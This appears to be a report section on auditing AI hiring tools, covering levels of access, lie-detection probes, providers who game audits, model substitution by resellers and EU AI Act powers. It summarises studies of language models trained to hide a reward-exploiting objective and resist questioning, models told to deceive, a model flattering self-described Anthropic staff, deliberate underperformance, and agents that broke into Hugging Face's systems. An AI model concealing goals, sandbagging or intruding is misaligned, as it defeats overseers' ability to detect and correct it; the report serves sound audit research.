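6. White-box and outside-the-box access help with all of these problems.

"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" (Casper et al., 2024) concludes that white-box and outside-the-box access allow substantially more scrutiny than black-box access alone, and that readers can't interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditors had.

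Queries can reveal a rare failure but can't rule one out. With white-box access, an auditor can calculate which small changes to an input would most change the output, and so find strings of apparent gibberish that no human tester would think to try. Such a string, hidden in a CV, might lift a weak candidate over the cut-off. Auditors without white-box access to a model can still find some of these attacks by working on open models. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from researchers who developed them on open models and then tried them on the closed ones.

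Internal access might also help show that a bias is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that may tell liberal and conservative users what they want to hear. An auditor with black-box access can only collect conversations and look for signs of this. If she can examine the activations and finds no trace of the user's politics in them, she has much better evidence that the model does not adapt its answers this way.

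The same test would probably be less conclusive in hiring, because a model that reads CVs is likely to represent the candidate's sex somewhere, whether or not it affects the score. An auditor would then have to change the activations as well as read them. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) lists techniques for this. In concept erasure, the auditor removes a feature such as gender from the model's internal representation and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. Causal mediation analysis, which researchers have used to detect gender bias in smaller language models, traces the effect of a change in the activations through to the output.

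The premise about explanations applies less to the name test than to most other tests. If a tester changes only the name and the score changes by more than chance would explain, the name caused the change. She still won't know what happened inside the model, but she may not need to. It is much harder to use queries to explain why one applicant scored 64.

White-box access to the model does not solve the problem of separate parts either. If the vendor's software dropped the second page of the applicant's CV, the model's weights would contain no sign of it. Outside-the-box access might help if it covered the vendor's source code, and it can also help auditors decide where to look. For example, Casper and colleagues note that a system trained on judgements from an unrepresentative group may have picked up that group's biases. Knowing how to fix the model matters a great deal to the vendor and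 the provider, but the applicant can contest her rejection without it.

Casper and colleagues surveyed what auditors can do with each kind of access. They did not measure how much an audit improves with more access, or whether more data would improve it as much.

### Trading access for data and computing power

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested how audit quality depends on these three resources. Instead of a human auditor, they used a probe, a small neural network trained to carry out one audit task. They varied how much of the audited model the probe could access, how many queries or transcripts it had, and how large it was, which was their measure of computing power. They trained a probe 64 times for each combination and scored it on cases not used in training. If many queries with little access gave the same quality as a few queries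 with deep access, an auditor could trade one for the other.

In all three experiments, the probe started with only the model's output. It then got a numerical signal, either the raw score behind a yes-or-no answer or a summary of the log-probabilities. It next got the hidden layers, the intermediate stages of the model's computation, starting with the one nearest the output.

#### Fairness gaps

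The fairness experiment used 1,650 small classifiers, programs that answer yes or no. Each took five numbers as input, one of which marked group membership. Goyal and colleagues trained some to have large gaps between the groups and others to have small ones. The probe received between 4 and 100 queries with their answers and had to estimate the gap.

More queries reduced the probe's average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, as long as the probe was reasonably large. Making the probe larger reduced the error by 2 to 10 points, while access to the classifier's internals reduced it by only 1 to 3. This is expected, because the gap is a difference between two averages of the classifier's outputs, which black-box access already provides.

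The probe needed so few queries because it had first been trained on 1,155 similar classifiers whose gaps were known. No auditor has a thousand hiring tools with known biases to train a probe on, so the sample sizes above are a better guide to how many CVs she needs.

#### Altered answers

In the second experiment, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. In hiring, this would be like receiving a woman's CV and reporting the result for a similar man's. The probe had to distinguish the honest responses from the altered ones.

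Goyal and colleagues measured success by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen altered response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

When the probe had only yes-or-no predictions, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries. Averaged over the amounts of data and computing power, adding the raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08, and adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. With all of these, the average AUROC was still only about 0.69. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more data made little difference.

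The result depends on how carefully the developer cheats. In Goyal and colleagues' study, the developer picked substitutes on which the model was about as confident as on the real input. When the researchers tried the cruder method of taking the nearest input with the opposite answer, the raw score alone was enough to detect the cheating almost perfectly. An auditor with grey-box access might therefore catch only careless cheating.

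#### Lies by language models

The third experiment used four open-weight language models from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba, with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A user asked whether a statement was true, for example "Bishkek is the name of a city", and a hidden system prompt told the model either to answer honestly or to deceive. When told to deceive, Meta's Llama replied that Bishkek was a traditional Kyrgyz dish. A reply counted as a lie if the model followed an instruction to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The probe had access to the question and the reply but not the system prompt.

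The table shows the average AUROC over the four models for the largest probe.

| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Text and log-probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Text, log-probabilities and one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Text, log-probabilities and six hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

With 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, the probe did slightly worse than with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, so the extra data nearly made up for the missing layer. For the Mistral model, the extra data more than made up for it (0.88 against 0.85). This makes it difficult to write a general rule about how much access a lie detector needs.

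These detectors did much worse on other kinds of lies. With full access and 3,000 transcripts, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. Detection was at about chance for both Llama and Mistral when the model picked a wrong multiple-choice answer for a user who had stated a harmful intent. More access sometimes made detection worse. On those multiple-choice lies, the Llama probe scored 0.57 with log-probabilities and 0.49 with all the hidden layers. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the extra detail lets the probe specialise in the lies it was trained on, and that the probe may partly detect the instruction to lie.

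This matters if an employer wants to check the reasons a hiring model gives for its scores. Nobody has told the model to deceive, and a wrong explanation may not be a lie. A high AUROC can also be misleading when lies are rare. A detector with an AUROC of 0.98 might catch 93% of lies and wrongly flag 7% of honest replies. If 1% of replies were lies, nearly 90% of the flagged replies would be honest.

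#### What the trade-offs mean for real audits

The findings support Casper and colleagues on altered answers, and mostly on lies, but not on average gaps between groups. Goyal and colleagues conclude that audit rules should specify access, data and computing power together for each purpose. That seems right, and it suggests a compromise. A researcher studying discrimination who is refused access to a model's activations could ask the provider for several thousand free queries instead.

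The exact exchange rates probably won't carry over to commercial systems. Two of the experiments used tiny classifiers and synthetic data, and the third used a benchmark and models whose weights anyone can download. The simulated auditors could not choose their next question based on the previous answer, read documents or examine logs. They also did not have to search for a rare failure, which is where Casper and colleagues' case for deeper access is strongest.

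Extra computing power cannot make up for access that falls below a certain minimum. Goyal and colleagues describe an outside investigation after autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, so more computing power would not have helped them test it. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from their report.

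### When a company answers auditors differently

A company can pass an audit without making its system fairer. If it recognises an auditor's requests by the account, special interface or test CVs she uses, it can change some of the answers or send the requests to a different model. Vadlamani and colleagues point to Volkswagen, whose cars detected emissions tests and polluted less during them. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) notes that researchers have observed online platforms behaving differently during audits than in normal operation.

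The company may not have to change many answers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) shows that the minimum number grows in proportion to the unfairness the company wants to hide and to the size of the smallest group in the test. In the test with 385 men and 385 women, the company could raise the women's selection rate from 40% to 50% by turning 39 rejections into passes. If the test included only 25 women, changing three rejections would be enough. An auditor should therefore include similar numbers from each group, even if few women apply for the job.

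One defence against altered answers is for the auditor to include queries whose true answers she already knows. Suppose the company alters m of n answers, and the auditor checks k of the n and notices every alteration among those she checks. Her chance of catching the company is 1 − (1 − m/n)ᵏ. If 39 of 770 answers are altered, she catches the company about 41% of the time with ten checks and about 93% with fifty.

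The auditor needs a source for the true answers. A cooperating employer could supply them by submitting the same CVs through its ordinary account, at a different time and in a different order. But a CV's score may vary from one run to the next, so a single mismatch proves little, and she would have to repeat each check.

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* proposes that auditors bring their own labelled data and compare the system's answers with the labels. The company can then distort its answers only so far before they become implausible. The method works best where correct answers exist. Auditors have no agreed list of good payroll clerks to check against, but they could label simpler facts, such as whether a candidate has the qualification the job advertisement requires.

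A company that chooses which records to hand over can cheat without altering any answers. It might give the auditor 500 past applications in which men and women happened to do equally well. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) studies how a company could construct such a sample and whether statistical tests can detect it. An auditor with reliable figures for all applicants can compare their age, experience and scores with those of the people in the sample. The paper describes an arms race between fakers and detectors, so a sample that passes today's tests may still have been chosen to mislead.

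An auditor may also collude with the company being audited. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers audits that combine reports from many auditors, some of whom might be colluding. Its system, Auditopus, compares each auditor's new results with that auditor's own history. An honest auditor who samples from a fixed set of queries should get results that vary only as much as chance predicts. The system never compares auditors with one another, so it does not penalise an honest one whose findings are unusual. But it needs repeated rounds, so it can't do much for a single audit.

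Most of these defences need only black-box access plus some independent information. Goyal and colleagues found that detection was no better than chance, but their probe classified each response by itself, with no second source for comparison. An auditor who can reach the same tool through a customer's account may not need to see any activations. The tool she tests can also differ from the one applicants face without any intent to deceive, for instance when the vendor updates it.

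### Searching for a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested how well auditors could find a flaw they knew nothing about. Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second model that scores its answers. Reward models have quirks, and the researchers made up about 50, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. They trained a language model to exploit these quirks and conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then tried to work out what was wrong with it.

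The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model through an API, failed. This seems to support Casper and colleagues, but only one team had restricted access, and it lacked both the weights and the data. The result therefore doesn't show whether the weights or the data mattered, and the other teams may simply have been better.

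A follow-up repeated the game with AI agents as the auditors, so it could be run many times. According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The most useful tools were those for interpreting the model's internals and searching its training data. However, Anthropic had developed the agents partly on the same game, so they may do worse on other models.

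Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B and released it. After they trained it to resist questioning, an automated interrogator almost never got it to reveal its objective, even when the interrogator already knew the objective. They also tried two less direct methods, having the model write the user's next message and having it continue a text about a strangely behaving assistant. These methods had revealed something about the quirks of Anthropic's original model in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, respectively, but they revealed almost nothing about those of the new one.

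They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into simpler features. One feature was active both when the model exploited quirks, such as citing a country's population for no reason or recommending films, and when it read the documents that described them. This might have given an auditor a lead, but they did not rerun the game with teams and say they are unsure whether the feature would have led anyone to the objective.

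In the largest comparison so far, however, black-box tools helped more than tools that used activations. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an AI agent investigate them with different tools. The agent succeeded if any of up to ten guesses was right. It did so in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 52% to 58% with the three best tools, all of them black-box. In each of these, a second model wrote many varied prompts so that the agent did not have to. Tools that used activations helped on some of the models that were easier to audit, but less than these three.

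One of the hidden behaviours was unequal treatment. The model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find this. When the second model repeatedly prompted the audited model to write the user's side of a conversation, the audited model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. With this clue, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

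Internal access may still be useful despite these results. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, was a small model from 2025 that often used its tools poorly, and a more capable one might get more out of activations. On the models that were hardest to audit, no tool of either kind improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. The AuditBench paper also cites a separate game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

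Two of the best black-box tools also require more than a normal chat window. One lets the auditor write the beginning of the model's reply, and the other has the model continue raw text outside the chat format. Commercial APIs often leave these features out. A provider could therefore make audits more effective by adding them to researchers' accounts, without revealing the model's weights or activations.

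### What each level can answer about the hiring case

The table below applies these findings to the rejected payroll applicant.

| Access | What an examiner can find out | What she cannot find out from it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box, provider's model | How the model scores CVs under a prompt she wrote herself | How the vendor's tool scores them |
| Black-box, vendor's tool | The selection-rate gap; whether a different name or career gap changes the score; how much the score varies between runs | What inside the tool causes a difference |
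| Grey-box | How close the model came to giving a different score; signs of clumsily altered answers | Whether a careful company altered the answers |
| White-box | Whether the model's internal representation of, say, sex affects the score; some hidden behaviours | What text and instructions the vendor sent to the model |
| Outside-the-box | Whether internal tests found a bias; possible sources of it in the training data | Whether the bias affected this applicant |
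| Deployment records | The CV text, prompt, score and cut-off in her case | Whether the tool disadvantages a group, unless the records cover many applicants |

Black-box access is usually enough to test a claim that the tool disadvantages women as a group, provided the tester can send hundreds of CVs and check that the answers are genuine. White-box access becomes important if the vendor disputes the cause, or if someone suspects a bias that appears only in unusual cases.

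Testing the applicant's own case takes far fewer different CVs but more runs of each. Someone could submit her CV fifty times under her own name and fifty times under a man's. If the scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, these 100 runs would measure the effect of the name to within about 1.6 points. She missed the cut-off by 6, so the test could show whether the name alone could account for her rejection. The test would be fair only if it used the deployment records from her case, because a different prompt might produce a different effect.

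A researcher may be unable to run either test, because the vendor sells its tool to employers and can refuse to give her an account.

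## Whether the tested model is the one that made the decision

A researcher who can't get an account for the vendor's tool can still buy ordinary access to the model behind it, if she knows which model that is. She can write her own screening prompt, send CVs to the provider's public endpoint (the address and model name a program uses to reach a hosted model) and see how the scores vary. The vendor can then object, often correctly, that she tested a different system from its own.

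### From the public endpoint to the applicant's score

The vendor's system prompt is probably the biggest difference between the tested model and the one that made the decision. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, kept the model the same, changed its instructions, and checked whether its answers to five simple multiple-choice questions still followed the same pattern. When they told DeepSeek's Flash model to answer in lowercase or in JSON, a common data format, at most 1% of their comparisons found a match. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was less sensitive to minor changes. These results don't show how far a hiring score would move, because scoring a CV is a different task from picking a letter or a colour, but they are a good reason not to rely on a guess at the vendor's prompt.

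The tool may also add documents to each request, such as the employer's job grades or notes on what the team needs. The researcher doesn't have these, and the employer may have edited them since the decision. The vendor may use different models for different requests, such as a cheaper one for short CVs or a backup when the usual one is overloaded. Two applicants for the same job could then get scores from different models.

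Some chatbots use information from a user's earlier conversations, so a recruiter who pastes CVs into one may get answers that depend on the candidates she discussed last week. This matters little if the vendor's tool sends each CV as a fresh request.

The employer sets the cut-off separately from the model. If the researcher finds that women score two points lower on average, the effect on the shortlist depends on where the cut-off was and how many candidates scored close to it.

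Chance also affects the score, because a model picks each piece of text partly at random. Suppose, as before, that the scores for one CV vary with a standard deviation of 4 points. The payroll applicant's 64 could be her average, in which case fewer than one run in ten would reach the 70 needed for the shortlist. Or her average could be 68, in which case about a third would. Nobody can tell which from a single score. Testers used to reduce this variation by setting the temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company removed the temperature setting from the October 2026 version of its API.

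### Why API tests can miss what users see

Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Black Box*, investigated whether consumer chatbots give different health advice to different people. They invented users who differed in location, browsing context, beliefs and social circumstances, and turned questionnaires on subjects such as vaccination into multi-turn conversations. They looked especially for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users when it should correct them.

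They ran into five obstacles:

- Factual questions got stable answers, which hid sycophancy that emerged only over a longer conversation.
- The chatbots' makers did not disclose whether location, cookies, account history or memory affected the answers, and the researchers could not always reset a session to a clean state.
- Terms of service, rate limits and bot detection restricted large-scale testing in a browser.
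- Checking answers for accuracy missed differences in tone, framing and omission, while a second model acting as judge might share the first one's bias.
- The chatbots changed without traceable version numbers, so nobody could reliably repeat a test.

Using the API would have made the tests easier to standardise, but an API request may bypass the consumer product's account memory, cookies, routing and safety filters. If the differences between users come from these features, an API study will miss them. Gorijavolu and colleagues report obstacles rather than measurements, so it remains unclear how often the API and the consumer product give different advice.

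In hiring, the vendor uses the API, so cookies are unlikely to matter. But a researcher who queries the model directly bypasses the vendor's prompt and software, which creates the same problem.

### Resellers that supply a different model

Some endpoints do not supply the model they advertise. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs". These services resell access to models such as GPT-5, often in countries where the official API is unavailable, and do not document where they get it. The researchers searched the published code of 2,113 papers from two 2024 conferences for the addresses of such services, then searched GitHub for other projects that used them. They found 17 services used in 187 papers, of which 116 had passed peer review.

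They then tested eight models on each of three popular services, a total of 24 endpoints. Their main tool, LLMmap, sends a model a set of questions and matches the replies against a database of known models. On 11 endpoints (45.83%), the closest match was not the advertised model. Another three matched the advertised model, but only loosely.

These 11 failures differ a lot in seriousness. In four of them, the closest match was a small open model from another company. For example, the "GPT-5" offered by two services most resembled GLM-4-9B. In other cases the match was a close relative of the advertised model, and one endpoint sold as GPT-5-mini looked like the more expensive GPT-5. Some of these failures may be errors by LLMmap. Zhang and colleagues checked it on six endpoints of their own, three that served the advertised model and three that did not, and it wrongly flagged the first three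 3% of the time. At that rate, fewer than one of the 11 failures would be expected to be a false alarm, although the error rate may be higher for models they did not test.

The largest drop in quality came from endpoints that passed the identity test. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered 83.82% of the questions in MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, through Google's official API, but only about 37% through the three resellers. LLMmap still identified the resellers' model as Gemini 2.5 Flash every time. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the real model with its reasoning switched off or sharply reduced to save money. Even if a vendor names its model truthfully, a researcher who tests that model with default settings could therefore get very different scores from those of the vendor's system.

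The study covers three services over four months in 2025 and has no data on how many hiring vendors buy from resellers. A vendor can avoid the problem by buying directly from the provider, but not by paying a reseller more, because price did not predict how much accuracy fell.

### A statistical test of identity

To check an endpoint, a tester can compare it with a reference she trusts, such as the provider's official API or an open model on her own computer. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that needs only the text of the replies:

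1. Send the same prompts many times to the reference and the endpoint, with the same settings.
2. Compare the replies to each prompt in pairs, counting the positions at which both have the same character.
3. Calculate a distance between the two sets of replies.
4. Shuffle the labels "reference" and "endpoint" among the replies and recalculate the distance, many times over. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the real one.

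The distance is called the Maximum Mean Discrepancy:

MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

Here y and y′ are two replies from the reference, z and z′ are two replies from the endpoint, k is the similarity of a pair, and E is the average over all such pairs. If both run the same model, a reply from one should resemble a reply from the other about as much as it resembles another reply from the same source, and the distance will be close to zero.

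Suppose a tester sends one CV five times to both the reference model and the endpoint and asks for a one-word verdict, with k equal to 1 if two verdicts agree and 0 if they do not. The reference returns "shortlist" every time and the endpoint returns "reject" every time, so the distance is 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. There are 252 ways to divide ten replies into two groups of five, and only two give a distance that large. The p-value is therefore 2/252, or about 0.008, which is strong evidence of a difference. If the endpoint had returned "reject" only three times, the distance would be 0.6 and the p-value about 0.17, so the tester would need more replies.

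In Gao and colleagues' simulations, the test detected altered models with a median power of 77.4%, using about ten replies per prompt. The altered models included watermarked ones and quantized ones, with weights stored at lower precision, as companies do to save money. In summer 2024, the researchers tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, at less than $1 per audit. Eleven of them differed from the weights Meta had released. One company's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

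Later studies found weaknesses in the test. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), its power to detect quantized versions of smaller models was below 20% and usually close to 5%. Differences in the software that runs a model could also produce false results. When Zhang and colleagues tried the test on their own endpoints, it missed about 19% of substitutions.

More access allows more sensitive tests. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) shows that log-probabilities, which only some APIs return, can reveal a change as small as one step of fine-tuning. The method in *DiFR* (2025) requires the tester to run the reference model herself and read its probabilities, so an outsider can't use it to check a closed model. *AgentProv* (2026) extends the MMD approach to AI agents by comparing which tools they use.

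Miao and colleagues' test needs only text and costs between $0.003 and $0.048 per audit. It works because models are bad at choosing at random, and each model picks certain options more often than others. The tester asks five questions 50 times each, and each question calls for a choice from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colours. She then compares the answers with 1,000 stored answers per question from the official model. For the four models whose costs they examined, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time. In simulations, it could also estimate what share of requests a reseller had sent to a substitute model.

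None of this settles the payroll case, because the vendor's tool only takes in CVs and returns scores, so nobody can give it a test question such as picking a colour. The vendor could run the test on its own supplier. An outside tester would need the vendor's cooperation and a reference that used the same system prompt, since a different prompt can make the right model fail. A failure could also result from an added document or another change in the software, rather than a substitute model. A dishonest reseller might recognise the test questions and send only those to the real model.

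However, the researcher may not need to prove that she tested the same model. If an employer gave her the real scores for a few dozen CVs, she could check whether her imitation of the tool produced similar ones. A good match would support her findings even if she never learned which model the vendor used.

### Updates and retirements

An endpoint that passes a test today may have run a different model in March. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) looked for prompts where two first words are almost equally likely. At the lowest temperature, the model sometimes answers such a prompt with one word and sometimes with the other, but after even a tiny change to the model, it usually gives only one. They checked 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Together AI, which hosted one of the eight, had announced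 that it was redirecting requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one.

Hourly checks would cost about 50 cents per endpoint per year on average, so a vendor or regulator could easily afford them. However, the method works best at the lowest temperature, which customers can't select in Anthropic's latest API. The 53 endpoints were mostly cheap, so the rate of change may differ for the leading companies' own services.

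Customers can reduce the risk by requesting a fixed version of a model (a snapshot). Anthropic says that since its 4.6 generation, each model name has referred to a single snapshot whose weights and configuration it does not update. Some of its older short names pointed to the latest dated version, so a log that contains only such a name may not show which version ran. Even a snapshot can behave differently if the provider changes the software or hardware that runs it. Chauvin and colleagues note that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks.

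Eventually the provider retires the snapshot. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. On 30 September 2026 it announced the retirement of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and requests to that model have failed since 30 November. If the vendor used it to score the payroll applicant in September and she complained in December, the vendor could no longer rerun her case through Anthropic's own API. It might still be able to do so through a partner such as Amazon Bedrock, which sets its own retirement dates. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access when it retires a model. It has promised to preserve the weights long term and hopes to make old models available again, but for now only Anthropic can run retired models that no partner still offers.

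OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and three months for specialised variants, but may retire previews with as little as two weeks' notice. It can retire models sooner for safety or compliance reasons. GPT-5 and o3 will shut down on 11 December 2026, six months after the announcement. The remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots will follow on 14 January 2027 with only three months' notice, although they appear to be generally available. OpenAI doesn't explain the shorter notice in its schedule. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown.

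Prompts can be lost too. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the closing date for a feature that stored reusable prompts on its platform, and told customers to move the text into their own code. A vendor that copied only its current prompt may have no record of earlier versions.

### Collecting evidence after an incident

Dehghantanha and Homayoun give the example of a financial firm whose AI assistant misbehaves after someone plants bad examples in the data used to fine-tune the model. They work through what each party could recover.

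| Investigator | Can collect | Can preserve | Can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Weights, fine-tuning data, training settings | Signed copies of the weights and data | With high confidence, that the planted examples caused the behaviour |
| Firm using the assistant | Logs, prompts, customer history, retrieved documents, records of the assistant's actions | Time-stamped copies of the logs, documents and settings | With medium confidence, that the documents alone did not cause it |
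| Outside investigator | Reported outputs and whatever the others hand over | Transcripts and the reported version name | With low confidence, that the assistant behaved harmfully, but not why |

Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe an invented case in which the provider updates the model before an outside investigator starts work, so she can't test the version that did the harm. The confidence levels they give for the case are their own judgements, and they say that nobody has yet evaluated their method across a set of real investigations.

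Dehghantanha and Homayoun also rank the evidence by how quickly it disappears. The contents of the processors' memory may be lost within a single request. The complete text sent to the model, including the system prompt and any retrieved documents, usually disappears with the request unless the system is set up to save it. Logs last longer, if they exist. The document store survives but keeps changing, while the weights and training data are the most stable. They point out that the evidence that would best explain an incident is often the hardest for the party first harmed to get, because the provider holds the weights and training data.

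That is true of poisoned training data but less true of the payroll case. There, the text that the vendor's tool sent to the model matters more, and it is among the first records to be lost. The provider may keep a copy in its own logs for a while. If it doesn't, an investigation that begins with the applicant's complaint can recover the text only if the vendor was already saving its requests when she applied.

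The vendor could have edited even a complete log after the complaint. A hash, a short code calculated from a file, would expose the edit if someone else had recorded the hash when the log was made, but it would not show that the log was accurate to begin with. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped link between an output and the exact model, settings and documents that produced it. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically but does not define such a link. Cryptographic proof of which model ran, covered in a later section, could supply part of it.

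### What to save on the day of a decision

The list below adapts Dehghantanha and Homayoun's inventory of evidence, and the advice that Zhang and colleagues give to researchers, to the payroll case. To be able to rerun the applicant's case later, the vendor and the employer would need to save:

- the CV as she submitted it, the text the tool extracted from it, and the job description
- the complete request to the model, including the system prompt and any retrieved documents
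- the endpoint, the exact snapshot, the date and time, and any switch to a backup model
- all the settings, such as temperature and reasoning effort, including defaults that the vendor never changed
- the full reply, with log-probabilities if the API returned them
- the version of the vendor's own software, the score it read from the reply, the cut-off, and what the recruiter saw and did
- a hash of these records, with a time stamp from someone other than the vendor

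The text for all four hundred applicants would take up only a few megabytes, not counting the original CV files, so storing it would cost little. Privacy is a stronger concern, because the records contain personal data about people who may never complain. The employer could restrict who can read the records and delete them once the deadline for a challenge has passed.

A rerun might not produce 64 again even with everything on the list, so the vendor would have to repeat it many times. If the provider had retired the model by then, the records could still reveal a mistake in how the tool handled her CV, but nobody could use them to find out what score she would have got with a different name.

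## What regulators and appointed evaluators can demand to see

A vendor that saved every item on that list could still refuse to show any of it to a researcher. A regulator may be able to order the vendor to hand over the records and the AI company to open the model itself for testing. But most outside testing of the leading models has been voluntary, which means the company can set the terms.

### EU powers over AI companies

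Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power under the EU's AI Act to demand information from developers of general-purpose models and to test the models. Before then, the Commission's AI Office could only engage with these companies informally, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. That spring, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model, but the Commission could not make Anthropic do the same with Mythos Preview. A spokesperson quoted in IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* promised that the Commission would get access, if it needed it, once its powers began. The Next Web reported that Anthropic agreed to give access in June, after months of EU requests.

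Article 91 gives the Commission outside-the-box access. It can request the documentation that the Act requires a provider to keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether the provider is complying. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline.

Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself, either to check compliance when the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient or to investigate "systemic risks" from the most capable models (*Article 92*, a copy of the legal text on artificialintelligenceact.eu). In both cases, the Commission must first consult a board of member states' representatives. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

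The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, sets out what the Commission can ask for in an evaluation, including API access, source code, model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. Access can extend to everything the provider's own employees have. This goes well beyond anything in the commercial or research programmes described earlier.

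The regulation also addresses problems that outside auditors often face. The Commission can specify how fast the model must respond and how many requests it must handle, so a provider can't give evaluators access and then limit them to 50 queries a day. It can also make the provider switch off logging of the evaluators' activity. Without logs of the test questions, the provider will find it harder to prepare special answers, although it will still know which connection the evaluators are using.

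When appointing experts, the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. A strict ban might have excluded many of the most experienced people, because they gained their experience by testing models under agreements with the companies. Providers can object to an appointment, but the Commission makes the decision.

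Refusing an information request or blocking an evaluation "is finable on its own", according to Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin quoted by The Next Web. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers help the rejected payroll applicant much less. The Act ties systemic risk to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, but a cheap, less advanced model can also rank CVs unfairly. The Commission's notice *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists threats to fundamental rights among the risks it covers, so the Commission could probably investigate a leading model that disadvantaged women across thousands of hiring tools, but it has no duty to do so. The vendor has a right to complain to the AI Office about the model's provider, for example if the provider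 withholds information the vendor needs. The Act gives the applicant no such right against the provider, and her complaint would go to a national authority.

### Access to the hiring tool

Market surveillance authorities are the national bodies that enforce the Act's rules on finished systems. For high-risk systems, such as tools for recruitment, credit scoring and deciding who gets public benefits, Article 74 gives them full access to the documentation and to the data used for training and testing, as far as their work requires. They can also get the source code, but only if they need it to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements and have exhausted other tests and checks or found them insufficient.

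In the payroll case, the vendor's source code might show why the tool dropped the second page of a CV. An authority would probably not need the code, because it could submit a two-page CV and look at what the tool extracted. Under Article 21 it can also ask for the system's automatic logs. The vendor and the employer must each keep any logs they control for at least six months. However, the Act does not require a hiring tool's logs to contain the full text sent to the model, and six months is not long if the applicant first complains to the employer and waits for an answer.

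The vendor cannot hand over information it never had about the model. If an authority cannot proceed for this reason, Article 75 lets it ask the AI Office to obtain the information from the model's provider, and the AI Office must pass on what it considers relevant within 30 days. This is the most promising route in the Act for the payroll case because it connects the national authority, which examines the tool, with the office that has power over the model's provider. Bodies that enforce equality law can also obtain documentation under Article 77 and, if that is not enough, ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test.

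Most of this has yet to take effect. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. They postponed the duties for recruitment, credit and benefits systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Until then, the right to inspect source code is of little use to an authority, because the requirements it would check do not yet apply. The duties for high-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from August 2028.

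Even after December 2027, a tool that was on the market before then will generally come under these duties only if its design changes significantly. Vendors will have to replace the models in their tools fairly often because providers retire them. It is unclear whether replacing the model would count as a significant change. If it does, most hiring tools built on commercial models would soon be covered. Otherwise, many could stay outside the rules for years.

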